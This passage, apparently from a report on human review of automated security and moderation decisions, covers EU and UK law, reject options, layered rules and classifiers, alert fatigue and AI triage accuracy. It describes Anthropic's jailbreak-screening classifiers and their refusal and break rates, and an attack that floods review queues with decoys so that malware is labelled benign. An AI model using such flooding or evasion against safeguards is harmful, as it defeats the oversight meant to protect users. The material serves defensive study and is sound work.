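Under the EU's *Digital Services Act* (2022), an online platform may remove a post or suspend an account automatically, but users can complain. Article 20, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires the platform to reverse its decision promptly if the complaint shows that it was unjustified. Appropriately qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means. Software may still sort complaints or draft replies. Reviewing only disputed cases saves work but misses people who are wrongly penalised and don't complain. If a suspension is serious enough, Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions, can also apply.

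Britain has relaxed its rules on automated decisions. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, fully in force since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A company may now generally automate significant decisions if it informs people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision still counts as solely automated if no human had "meaningful" involvement, but ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

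The Act created a new legal basis for using personal data for certain purposes, including detecting and preventing crime. According to the law firm Wiggin, companies that use it don't have to carry out the usual assessment of their legitimate interests. But Article 22B forbids solely automated significant decisions that rely even partly on this basis. A bank that wants its classifier to close accounts for suspected fraud without human involvement must therefore find another legal basis.

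The EU may also change its law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, says the European Commission proposed to move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop that change. The member states agreed their position on the whole package, the Digital Omnibus, in October 2026. They must now negotiate with the other EU institutions (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), so the original Article 22 still applies.

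| Law | Decisions covered | When a person must take part |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Those with legal or similarly significant effects | Before the decision, unless an exception applies |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Those with legal or similarly significant effects | Usually afterwards, if the person asks; beforehand in some cases, such as those relying on the new crime-prevention basis |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Platforms' decisions about users' content and accounts | When a user complains |

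### Does a person add anything?

One objection to requiring human review is that a company is accountable for its software whether or not an employee approves each decision. The Dutch authority fined Uber because nobody had reviewed the suspensions. A reviewer may also make more mistakes than the classifier, and the requirement could then harm the people it is meant to protect.

But the fine came years after the events, and it doesn't restore the drivers' lost income. A reviewer who can reverse a suspension can act the same day and consider facts the classifier never received, such as a closed road that explains a detour. The case for human involvement is strongest when the affected person has something relevant to say and the reviewer has time to listen, but it is weak when the reviewer sees only the classifier's score and the features it used.

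This limit is a political choice, as the difference between the British and EU rules shows, and legislators can change it. A new law would not affect Cohen's proof or give a detector the facts it lacks about a particular laboratory.

Suppose the payroll computer in the earlier example is running an unfamiliar file-sharing program. The security team can't be certain that the program will never spread, but it can still cut the computer off from the rest of the network. To find out whether the upload was allowed, the team has to ask the head of payroll. If the university then considers dismissing the employee who installed the program, a manager has to hear the employee's explanation and be free to accept it. These steps can't replace one another, because whether the program is safe to run doesn't depend on whether the employee had permission.

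## Rules and human reviewers above the classifier

Organisations usually place hand-written rules and human reviewers above a security classifier. The classifier handles a volume that can reach billions of cases a day. An engineer can write a rule within minutes and without training data. Rules can also express policy, such as a company's ban on file sharing, which a classifier can't learn from traffic. Reviewers add judgement and can investigate a case by phoning the cardholder or reading the contract. Their verdicts also provide new labels for training the next classifier. Reviewers are the slowest and most expensive layer, so organisations have to choose carefully which cases to send them.

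### When a review is worth its cost

A classifier with a reject option can pass an uncertain case to someone else instead of deciding it. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues trace the idea in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) to work that includes a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. Under Chow's rule, the classifier takes the action with the lowest expected loss.

Suppose the score p is the true probability that a case is an attack. A miss costs 100, a false alarm costs 20, a review costs 2, and the reviewer is always right. The expected costs are then:

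- pass the case: 100p
- block the case: 20(1 − p)
- review the case: 2

A review is cheaper than passing the case if 100p > 2, so if p is above 0.02. It is cheaper than blocking if 20(1 − p) > 2, so if p is below 0.90. The system should therefore pass cases that score below 0.02, block those above 0.90 and send everything in between to the reviewer. For a miss cost M, a false alarm cost F and a review cost R, the band is

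R/M < p < 1 − R/F

Without a reviewer, the best single threshold would be 20/120, or about 0.17. A case with that score costs 16.7 on average whether the system passes or blocks it, so reviewing it saves the most. If a review cost more than 16.7, no case would be worth reviewing.

Many papers use a simpler version in which both kinds of error cost 1. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a review cost of 0.2, which puts the band between 0.2 and 0.8. It points out that the system only needs to determine which of the three regions a case falls in, not its exact probability. Scores of 0.88 and 0.96, for example, lead to the same decision.

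Errors near the edges of the band do matter. If 5% of the cases that score 0.01 are really attacks, passing cases with that score costs an average of 5 each, while reviewing them would cost 2 each. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier findings that Chow's rule does poorly when the probability estimates are far off.

### Reviewers who make mistakes or run out of time

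Now suppose the reviewer misses 10% of attacks and wrongly blocks 5% of benign cases. The reviewer's time still adds 2, the missed attacks add 0.10 × 100p, and the false alarms add 0.05 × 20(1 − p), for a total of 3 + 9p.

| Score | Pass | Block | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer who errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 19.8 | 2 | 3.1 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 19 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 0.20 | 20 | 16 | 2 | 4.8 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 10 | 2 | 7.5 |
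| 0.70 | 70 | 6 | 2 | 9.3 |
| 0.95 | 95 | 1 | 2 | 11.6 |

The band shrinks to between 0.03 and 0.59, with nearly all of the change at the upper end. At a score of 0.70 most cases are attacks, and a reviewer who misses a tenth of those attacks does more damage than a system that blocks every case. Sending the most suspicious cases to hurried reviewers may therefore make an organisation's results worse.

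Real reviewers can differ much more than in this example. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026), three analysts reviewed the same queue of alerts and escalated 62%, 17% and 24% of them.

If the band contains too many cases to review, the system should send reviewers the ones where a review saves the most. The effect is the same as if each review cost more. If a perfect reviewer has time only for cases where a review saves at least 8, the band narrows to between 0.10 and 0.50, and the classifier passes everything below 0.10 and blocks everything above 0.50.

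The band narrows toward a score of 0.17 rather than 0.5. A review saves 14.7 at 0.17 and only 8 at 0.5, so a team that sorts its queue by closeness to 0.5 will review the wrong cases. Sorting by closeness to 0.5 may still be a good way to choose which cases to label for training.

### Matching cases to reviewers

Chow's rule treats reviewers as interchangeable. In learning to defer, a system also estimates how likely each reviewer is to be right about a particular case. Suppose Anna has a 95% chance of being right about case 1 and a 90% chance on case 2, while Ben has a 90% chance on case 1 and a 60% chance on case 2. Each has time for one case. If the system gives case 1 to Anna because she is better at it than Ben, Ben gets case 2 and the expected number of correct decisions is 1.55. If it gives case 1 to Ben and case 2 to Anna, the expected number is 1.80.

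Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, built a system that makes such choices for a whole batch of cases at once. One model estimates the probability of fraud, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to be right. A solver then assigns the cases to minimise the expected cost of errors without exceeding any analyst's workload limit. The system needs only one analyst's verdict per training case, whereas earlier methods generally assumed that every analyst had judged every case, which few companies can arrange.

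They tested it on synthetic bank account applications, 1.1% of which were fraudulent. Nine simulated analysts and a classifier shared the alerts about equally. Error costs fell by 8.4% on average over six scenarios. In one scenario, errors were equivalent to 4.58 missed frauds per 100 alerts with the classifier alone, 4.0 when alerts were shared randomly between the classifier and analysts, and 3.4 with the new method. About half of the reduction therefore came from simply involving the analysts.

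The other half depends on predicting people's mistakes, which didn't always work. In the two scenarios where false alarms were penalized least, the model was worse than random at ranking how likely analysts were to be right. In one of these, the method did no better than sharing the work at random.

The analysts' errors also came from a formula. Few data exist on several real analysts judging the same cases, and *FiFAR* (2023), which compares such methods in 300 fraud scenarios, uses synthetic experts too. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes L2DHF, a system that learns from analysts' preferences which alerts to put first and which to defer. It lists disagreement between analysts as an open problem for this approach.

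Alves and colleagues mention two practical risks. Some methods train the classifier with little weight on the cases likely to go to analysts, so it will do badly on them when analysts are absent. Also, if the best analyst always gets the hardest cases, that analyst's error rate will look worse than everyone else's. Alves and colleagues suggest giving each analyst some random cases so their error rates can be compared fairly.

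### Rejecting unfamiliar cases

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons to reject a case. In ambiguity rejection, the case resembles both attacks and benign cases, and a score near the middle of the range shows this. In novelty rejection, the case resembles nothing in the training data, and the score can be badly misleading because a classifier may confidently label a new malware family as benign.

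Transcend, a 2017 system for malware detection, addresses this with a method borrowed from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that measures how unusual a new case is compared with past ones. For a linear classifier such as Drebin, it works as follows:

1. The classifier labels a new app, say as benign.
2. The system measures how far the app lies from the classifier's decision boundary. A small distance means that the app is a poor fit for its class.
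3. It counts how many known benign apps, held out from training, fit as badly or worse. If 6 out of 200 do, the app's p-value is 6/200, or 0.03.
4. If the p-value is below the threshold for that class, say 0.10, the system rejects the prediction and quarantines the app.

In *Transcending Transcend*, Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) found two serious problems with the original Transcend. It had to train a new classifier for every training example, which they estimated would take 1.9 years of processor time on their data. Its developers had also simulated drift by joining two datasets, which made the later apps unnaturally easy to recognise as new. Barbero's group built a successor, Transcendent, which holds out examples in large groups and takes 11 to 46 hours.

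Drebin was trained on Android apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next 48 months. Without rejection, the area under time (AUT) of its F1 score was 0.48. In the best version of rejection, ten models vote on whether to accept each prediction, and the AUT on accepted apps was 0.95. A version with one model, which needs less computation, raised the AUT from 0.44 to 0.76. Rejecting predictions based on the classifier's own probabilities gave an AUT of at most 0.53 on accepted apps.

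These figures exclude the rejected apps, which somebody still has to examine. Transcendent rejected about 26 apps a day, roughly a fifth of the total, although Barbero and colleagues had set it to reject under 15%. In two versions, F1 on the rejected apps was zero, which means the classifier would have misclassified all the malware among them. Barbero and colleagues infer that it would have misclassified every rejected app, but F1 ignores benign apps that a classifier correctly passes. Only about a tenth of all the apps were malicious, so at least half of the rejected ones must have been benign. Reviewers may therefore have spent much of their time on apps that the classifier had classified correctly.

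A later test gave much weaker results. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) compared sixteen combinations of detector and confidence score on Android apps from July 2022 to December 2024, with 400 new labels a month. The 400 apps a detector was least confident about made up 11.7% of a month's apps on average and contained only 17% to 31% of its errors, so most errors were among predictions it was more confident about.

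Withholding the least certain predictions lowered F1 on the remaining apps for nine of the sixteen combinations. This can happen when a detector is unsure mainly about apps it has labelled malicious, because withholding those predictions removes correct detections faster than errors. The choice of confidence score can determine whether F1 rises or falls. For one detector, with identical predictions, one score lowered F1 by 13.3 points and another raised it by 4.1.

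Transcendent gained the most, between 6 and 7 points, but its best F1 on accepted apps was only 45%. It also lost about 1.3 points a month, much like the underlying detectors. Herzog and colleagues tested newer apps than Barbero and colleagues had. They also set the thresholds from past scores without labels, to match a fixed workload, whereas Barbero and colleagues used labelled examples to find the thresholds that gave the best F1. An organisation with few labels should probably expect results closer to those of Herzog and colleagues.

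Another approach is to train classification and rejection together. *DRMD* (2025) does this with deep reinforcement learning. It reports beating other methods by an average of 5.2 points of AUT without rejection and 14.5 with it, though both leads varied widely between settings. In the test by Herzog and colleagues, DRMD had the highest F1, but rejecting its least certain predictions by their threshold rule raised that score by only 0.1 points.

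Even an imperfect reject option has two uses. Engineers can tell from a rising rejection rate that the model is going out of date, before any labels arrive. A reject option also allows a milder response to doubtful cases. Barbero and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask for proof of identity when it is confident that an account is fake, and set only a simple puzzle at the next login when it isn't.

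### Google's advertising system in 2011

The system Sculley and colleagues describe combined all three layers. Many models scored each advertisement and the page it led to. The system acted automatically on high-confidence verdicts, and experts examined some of the rest.

Google used a cascade for some of the harder categories. A broad model that took little compute first removed advertisements that were clearly harmless, and more specialised models then each checked the rest for one kind of violation. A cascade catches an attack only if both stages flag it, so if the first stage flags 99% of attacks and the second flags 95% of those, the cascade catches 94%. The first model therefore needs very high recall, but its false alarms matter less because the second stage can correct them.

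Google tried cheap crowd workers as reviewers, but their labels weren't good enough, so it relied on trained experts. It needed them for several purposes at once: to decide hard cases, to label training data, to spot new kinds of abuse and to measure how well the whole system worked. One sample of advertisements served all of these:

1. The system separated advertisements by language and then into new ones, recently blocked ones and all others still running.
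2. It combined the models' scores into one probability and sorted each group into bins by that probability.
3. It took a chosen number from every bin. High-scoring bins contained bad advertisements that the models had not yet blocked, and middle bins were most useful for training.
4. Within a bin, it favoured advertisements that many people saw, without ignoring the rest.

In the last step, the program divided each advertisement's views by a random number between 0 and 1 to get its priority, then picked the advertisements with the highest priorities. An advertisement with 1,000 views and a random number of 0.5 gets a priority of 2,000. One with 100 views and a random number of 0.02 gets 5,000. If an expert has time to check only one, the program chooses the one with 100 views and counts it as 2,000 views in the statistics, because it stands in for many small advertisements that nobody checked.

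Compared with drawing a separate sample for each purpose, this raised the experts' "effective impact" by 50% and cut the time needed for unbiased measurements to about a tenth. Sculley and colleagues don't define effective impact, but it presumably accounts for how many people would have seen each bad advertisement. The sample also avoided the problem of selective labels, because an expert can judge a blocked advertisement without the public seeing it.

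Experts could also write rules. Sculley and colleagues, whose background was in machine learning, were surprised that these rules could reach extremely high precision. The rules accounted for less than 4% of the system's total impact, but they let Google respond to a new kind of attack within minutes of discovering it. That share understates their value, because they worked during the hours when no trained model for that attack existed.

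New reviewers also started work in stages. According to Search Engine Land's *Behind The Scenes In Google's Battle Against Bad Ads*, they first practised on advertisements that weren't running, then moved to ones with little traffic and finally to ones that many people would see. Senior experts regularly re-rated a sample of their decisions.

### Facebook's policy engine

Facebook gave rules a larger role. Its policy engine, which Stein and colleagues describe, sat above the classifiers and treated their scores as inputs. Each policy was a condition that was either true or false, linked to a response such as blocking an action, demanding extra proof of identity or disabling an account. One policy moved a message to the spam folder if it met all of these conditions:

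- it arrived through the private messages channel
- it contained at least one link
- the classifier for fake accounts gave a score above 0.41
- the classifier for bad links gave a score above 0.74

A score of 0.41 alone would be weak grounds for acting. But if 5% of honest messages exceed the first threshold and 1% exceed the second, only 0.05% exceed both, provided the two classifiers' errors are independent. Their errors usually overlap, so the true figure is higher.

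Stein and colleagues deliberately kept policy out of the learned models. People in one region may object to a friend request that people elsewhere would welcome, and the administrator of one page may want stricter spam filtering than another. If engineers build such preferences into the training labels, they have to relabel the data and retrain the model whenever a preference changes. With a separate policy layer, they can change one line instead. A rule can also confine a classifier to the channel where it works well, which Stein and colleagues found could raise precision considerably with little loss of recall.

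The engine could also test whether a policy worked by evaluating it for a small holdout group without carrying out the response. If a classifier labelled certain friend requests as unwanted, for example, engineers could check how many of them recipients in the holdout group turned down. This serves the same purpose as letting a random sample of suspicious orders through, and it has a similar drawback, because users in the holdout group receive the spam.

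### Layered safeguards on language models

Companies that offer AI models now use similar layers to stop people from obtaining dangerous help. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first design in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The "constitution" is a written list of what the model may and may not help with. Developers use language models to generate examples of permitted and forbidden requests from this list, then train classifiers on these examples to screen conversations. The written rules therefore shape the classifier through its training data, instead of being applied on top of it as at Facebook. Changing the policy requires new examples and retraining, but the developers can generate the examples automatically.

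In a sample of 5,000 conversations from ordinary use, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. They increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a cascade like Google's that reduces the computation needed. A small program called a probe reads the model's internal activity and checks every exchange. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. If a classifier needs half as much computation as the model it protects, using it on 5.5% of traffic adds less than 3% to the total.

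| Design | Added computing cost | Share of ordinary requests refused | Rate at which testers found serious weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 0.00885 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.00878 |
| Production version with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.00505 |

The production version takes the least compute to run and is the hardest to break, though it refuses slightly more requests than the other two. Its refusal rate is far below that of the 2025 design, but the two papers measured refusals on different traffic.

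A refusal rate of 0.05% is very low for users, but precision can still be poor. In a million requests, the system would send about 55,000 to the second stage and refuse 500. If ten of the million were real attempts to get forbidden help, at most ten of the 500 refusals, or 2%, would be justified. Anthropic may reasonably accept that, since a wrongly refused user can rephrase the question and a successful attacker might do great harm. Closing an account because of one refusal would be much harder to justify. The company would need more evidence, such as repeated attempts or a human review.

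### How rules go wrong

Rules don't adapt, a weakness classifiers share only in part, so a rule written against last year's phishing campaign may now catch only innocent messages. In the five-month trial of a product-abuse model described earlier, the existing rules were much less precise than the model. Google's rules were very precise, but perhaps partly because Google monitored every rule automatically and removed those that had stopped working.

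Rules can also conflict. One may allow all mail from a trusted supplier while another blocks a link that the supplier's hijacked account is sending. A system with 200 rules has 19,900 pairs that could interact, too many to check by hand. Engineers can reduce the risk by setting an order of precedence and testing each new rule on past traffic to see which decisions it changes.

Attackers can evade a fixed rule more easily than most classifiers because the rule often depends on a single visible limit, like the shop's €500 limit for reviewing orders in the earlier example. Defenders can vary the limit at random, and they can also combine the rule with classifier scores that attackers can't see.

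However, combining components also creates weaknesses. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* describes attacks on deployed systems by researchers who had full access to them. The flaws they found were often in the program logic that combined several models' outputs. If the first model failed to stop an invalid input, for example, later models received data they weren't designed to handle. Making each model more accurate doesn't fix such flaws. But attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even with full knowledge of the system, so it helps to cut off anyone who submits several bad inputs in a row.

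The speed that makes rules valuable also spreads their mistakes. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to the program that watches for attacks on its customers' Windows computers. The update contained new detection settings, which work much like rules, and no new program code. One setting used a 21st input value, but the program supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when the program tried to read the missing value. CrowdStrike's checking software had approved the update because of a fault. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had affected 8.5 million computers, and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

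CrowdStrike already released new versions of its program in stages, but it sent detection settings to all customers at once to protect them against new attacks as soon as possible. It began releasing those settings in stages only after the failure. If it had sent the update to 1% of the computers first and waited 15 minutes, it might have crashed about 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million. The delay would have done little harm, because even an attack that grows a hundredfold in a day, as in the Facebook engineers' example, grows by only about 5% in 15 minutes.

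Facebook had a similar safeguard in 2011. It copied a fraction of its traffic to a separate set of machines, where engineers could measure how a new model or feature affected speed and reliability before it reached users. Such tests find crashes and delays within minutes. They are less useful for catching a rule that wrongly suspends accounts, because engineers learn of those errors only when users complain, perhaps days later. Reviewers can instead check a random sample of a new rule's first suspensions, while an hourly limit restricts how many accounts it can suspend.

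## How well human review works and how much of it AI can take over

Human reviewers can correct a classifier only if they examine its alerts and judge them well. In 2013, attackers broke into the network of the American retailer Target and installed malware to steal customers' card data. A detection tool that Target had bought months earlier for $1.6 million raised an alarm. Staff in Bangalore saw it and told their colleagues in Minneapolis, who did nothing. The tool could also have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had turned that function off.

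### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that happens when reviewers face too many alerts, most of them harmless. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) suggest that earlier false alarms may have made the staff in the Target case sceptical. They surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven security operations centres. Fourteen of the 20 surveyed agreed that their tools often raised false alarms, and two disagreed.

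The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate. Most of those alarms were what analysts call benign triggers, in which a rule correctly matches activity that is legitimate at that site. One team had a rule that flagged the database command "drop table" in network traffic, because attackers use it to destroy data. One of its customers sold drop tables, apparently a kind of folding side table, and every sale set off the alarm. The team couldn't switch the rule off because it might also catch a real attack.

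Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, collected 115 million alerts from one centre over four years, or about 79,000 a day. No team can read that many, so most alerts get no individual attention.

### How often analysts are right

Interviews can't show how accurate analysts are. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested 12 analysts at one European security operations centre on six cases from its own records. The analysts had 30 minutes to decide whether each alarm was real and explain why. They got 60 of the 72 decisions right, but gave a valid explanation for only 22 of those 60. In one case, 11 analysts correctly recognised some developers' traffic as harmless, but only one of them could explain why.

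Two of the cases were real attacks. The 12 analysts missed them in 5 of 24 decisions, or 21%, about twice the 10% assumed for the imperfect reviewer in the earlier cost example. Three analysts dismissed an alarm about a computer contacting a server that controls hijacked machines. Many analysts complained afterwards of missing information, although nearly all of it was in the logs or the centre's database of devices.

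Twelve people are too few for a precise estimate. They had only about five minutes per case and couldn't confer, so they might do better in their ordinary work. On the other hand, they knew they were being tested and had only six cases instead of a whole shift's worth, so they might do worse.

### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two errors that result from it. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by confirming a wrongful suspension. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it.

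Researchers disagree about how strongly automation bias affects experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks close to their real work.

A trial with professional security analysts found a strong effect, but only for one kind of advice. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft product that judges emails that employees report as suspicious. Bono works for Microsoft, so this is a vendor's result. The trial randomly assigned 167 outside analysts to three groups and gave each person 25 emails. One group saw the AI's verdicts and reasons, another got the emails in the AI's order of priority without knowing it,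 and a control group worked without AI. The AI had made no mistakes on the trial emails, so Bono replaced some of its verdicts with false ones.

| Email and AI verdict | Analysts wrong with AI | Analysts wrong without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, AI correct | 12% | 18% |
| Malicious, AI wrong | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, AI correct | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless, AI wrong | 54% | 48% |

When the AI wrongly called a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw the verdict missed the email almost three times as often as those who didn't. But the analysts had reason to follow the AI, since Bono had told them, accurately, that its "harmless" verdicts were right 95% of the time. At the rates in the table, an analyst would make about four errors in a queue of 25 emails with the AI, compared with eight without it. Nearly all of that improvement comes from fewer false alarms, since both groups would miss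 about one of the five malicious emails.

Adding explanations doesn't reliably improve human review. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites a deployed tool that explained its output but was little used and didn't make analysts more accurate. According to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can even increase over-reliance unless people can check them easily. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation does reduce over-reliance, but it takes more of their time. An organisation might therefore do this only for a random share of cases, which would also show how often reviewers who haven't seen the system's verdict disagree with it.

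### What a few reviews add

Tired or biased reviewers can still be very useful if their verdicts also train the classifier. In the malware experiment by Miller and colleagues, 80 reviews a day raised recall by 17 percentage points. The first ten added an average of half a point each, and the next 70 added about 0.17 points each. With 80 reviews a day, the detector did almost as well as it would have with correct labels for all its training data.

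Those 80 reviews covered only about 7% of the programs that arrived each day. The gain was larger than the reviews alone could have produced because each verdict went into the training data for the next week's classifier, which could then recognise related programs that nobody had reviewed. With 80 reviews a day and a 1% false positive rate, the system caught 44% of the 6,873 malicious programs that no antivirus product had flagged when they first appeared.

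When Miller and colleagues made their simulated reviewer miss 20% of malware and wrongly flag 5% of benign programs, the classifier's recall fell by only 5 percentage points at a 1% false positive rate. That miss rate is close to the one Moosmann's group measured in people. However, the simulated reviewer's errors were random and did not increase with fatigue. If human reviewers keep making the same mistake about one malware family, the classifier will learn it.

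### Flooding the review queue

An attacker can overload human reviewers with harmless alerts. Suppose a team can examine 100 alerts a day and receives 200 that look equally serious, ten of them caused by real attacks. If the team picks at random, it will examine five of the ten on average. If an attacker sets off another 800 harmless alerts that look the same, that average falls to one.

The same tactic could do more lasting damage to a system like the one Miller and colleagues built, which sends the most suspicious undecided programs to human reviewers first and labels the rest benign. An attacker could submit many harmless programs designed to look slightly more suspicious than a new piece of malware. The decoys would use up the reviews, and the malware would enter the training data as benign. The researchers didn't test this attack, but the way their system chooses labels would allow it.

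Network growth can have a similar effect without an attacker. In the simulated company network of *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, analysts could tolerate ten false positives a day. When the number of machines and people on the network grew tenfold, the share of attacks found within that limit fell by half.

Defenders can group similar alerts so that 800 copies take up one place in the queue, and limit how many places any one source can fill, as with users' spam reports. Reserving some reviews for randomly chosen cases also helps, because an attacker can't push those out by making decoys look more suspicious.

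The organisation must also decide what happens to cases that nobody has time to review. If the system lets them through, flooding the review queue helps attackers get in. If it blocks them, an attacker can flood the queue to shut out honest users. A payment system, for example, could hold payments above a certain amount and let smaller ones through, which would limit the harm in both cases.

The attack also has a slower version. Security teams often silence rules that keep firing on harmless activity, so an attacker could trigger the same rule with harmless activity every day for weeks before doing something malicious that also triggers it.

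### Wrongly suspended accounts at Meta

In 2025, many people complained that Meta had suspended their Facebook or Instagram accounts by mistake, often after accusing them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. More than 500 of them contacted the BBC, and over 36,000 signed a petition. Meta acknowledged some errors but denied that the problem was widespread (OECD, *Meta's AI Moderation Wrongly Bans Thousands of Instagram and Facebook Users*, 2025).

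BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* includes the case of a former teacher from London, whom it calls Ryan. Instagram suspended him in May 2025 under its child exploitation rules, and he spent a month appealing. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked the case in June and upheld the accusation. At the end of July, Instagram restored his account, apologised and told him he had done nothing wrong. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about the case, he lost the account again, along with his Facebook account.

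In Ryan's case, a person apparently confirmed the AI's mistake. Users also complained that AI handled their appeals, and that they could reach a human only by paying for a subscription. Meta didn't respond to those claims. None of the users the BBC interviewed had learned which post broke the rules. Without knowing that, a user can't explain the post to the reviewer, who then has only the information the classifier had.

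The complaints can't show how often Meta was wrong. Some people who complained may have deserved their suspensions, and some who were wrongly suspended may not have complained. But even a low error rate can affect thousands of people. Meta said in July 2025 that it had removed 635,000 accounts linked to sexualised comments and imagery involving children. If 1% of those removals were mistakes, Meta wrongly removed 6,350 accounts.

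The problem continued in 2026. In CTV News' *Albertans among users frustrated over suspended Instagram accounts*, a music producer accused under the same rules says Meta promised to answer his appeal within one or two days, but he had heard nothing after about 130 days. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions, received more than 750 comments for its first case about a disabled account. Many came from people who said they couldn't appeal or that the whole process seemed automatic. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Board asks platforms to give detailed reasons, let users explain their appeals in writing and prioritise human review in borderline cases.

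### How analysts use language models

Security analysts mostly use language models to understand what they are looking at. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a field study in which 45 analysts sent 3,090 queries to a model over ten months but made the decisions themselves. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* reports that 31% of those queries asked for help in understanding commands and 22% involved writing or editing text. The study covered one organisation and didn't measure whether the analysts' investigations improved. The average analyst sent only about seven queries a month, and regular use was concentrated in part of the group.

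AI also needs supervision when it writes incident summaries. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* describes another study, in which 18 analysts worked with summaries of 50 real incidents. Summaries that a model wrote alone often left out critical details or got facts wrong. When analysts and the model wrote them together, the analysts saved effort and the summaries were easier to read.

### How accurate AI triage is

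Triage is the first check of an alert, in which a reviewer closes it or passes it on for investigation. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested models on 100 alerts, half of them real attacks. GPT-5 judged 98% correctly and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 96%. In a second set of 35 alerts, each model caught four of the five attacks. These scores are impressive, but the sets are small. GPT-5 flagged none of the 50 harmless alerts in the first set, but a model that wrongly flags nearly 6% of harmless alerts could also get this result by chance.

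The results were much worse when models had to find the evidence themselves. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, one alert at a time and let it search a recorded company network. They tested five common ways of organising the work, using 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to attacks. The best of the five missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%.

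Many of the misses followed searches that returned nothing. With one design, the model dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. An empty result may only mean that the model searched for the wrong thing. Asking the model to check its own work made its decisions less accurate. In one design, the check corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 right ones, and in another it corrected 25 and reversed 132.

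Tsegai and colleagues then built a system, AIDA, that divides the work:

1. One copy of the model plans the searches and a second carries them out.
2. The first copy proposes a verdict and cites its evidence.
3. A third copy, which sees the evidence but not the first one's reasoning, challenges the verdict.
4. A fourth decides or asks for more evidence. It needs stronger grounds to close an alert than to pass it on.

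AIDA missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people. The comparison probably makes AIDA look better than it is, because the researchers designed it after studying failures on the same alerts. All 220 alerts from two rules about web server errors were also related to attacks, so a team that simply escalated those and closed everything else would have missed five attack alerts, two fewer than AIDA, with no false alarms. The team would need past labels to know this, but the test doesn't show that AIDA can find attacks that a simple rule would miss.

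Newer models can still dismiss real attacks. In the simulations of *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, which used Google's Gemini models, a model removed 90% of the false positives it was given. But it also closed every alert for 31% to 44% of the attacks, so no analyst would have heard of them. Further training could make this worse. When the researcher trained a small open model by rewarding correct verdicts, the model closed 43% to 86% of alerts for unfamiliar types of attack, compared with 36% before.

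A system that gave the model less authority did better. A fixed policy sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and the model could close others only if its confidence was at least 0.9. With Gemini 4 as the model, the system found 61% of attacks in three simulations, with 5.8 false positives a day. The policy sent 80% of the detected attacks to analysts regardless of the model's output, and the model wrongly closed none of the 25 attacks it decided. In three new simulations, the model wrongly closed four attacks, and the system found 57% of attacks. The system found only 17% of attacks of types that had not been used to tune it.

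### How much time AI saves

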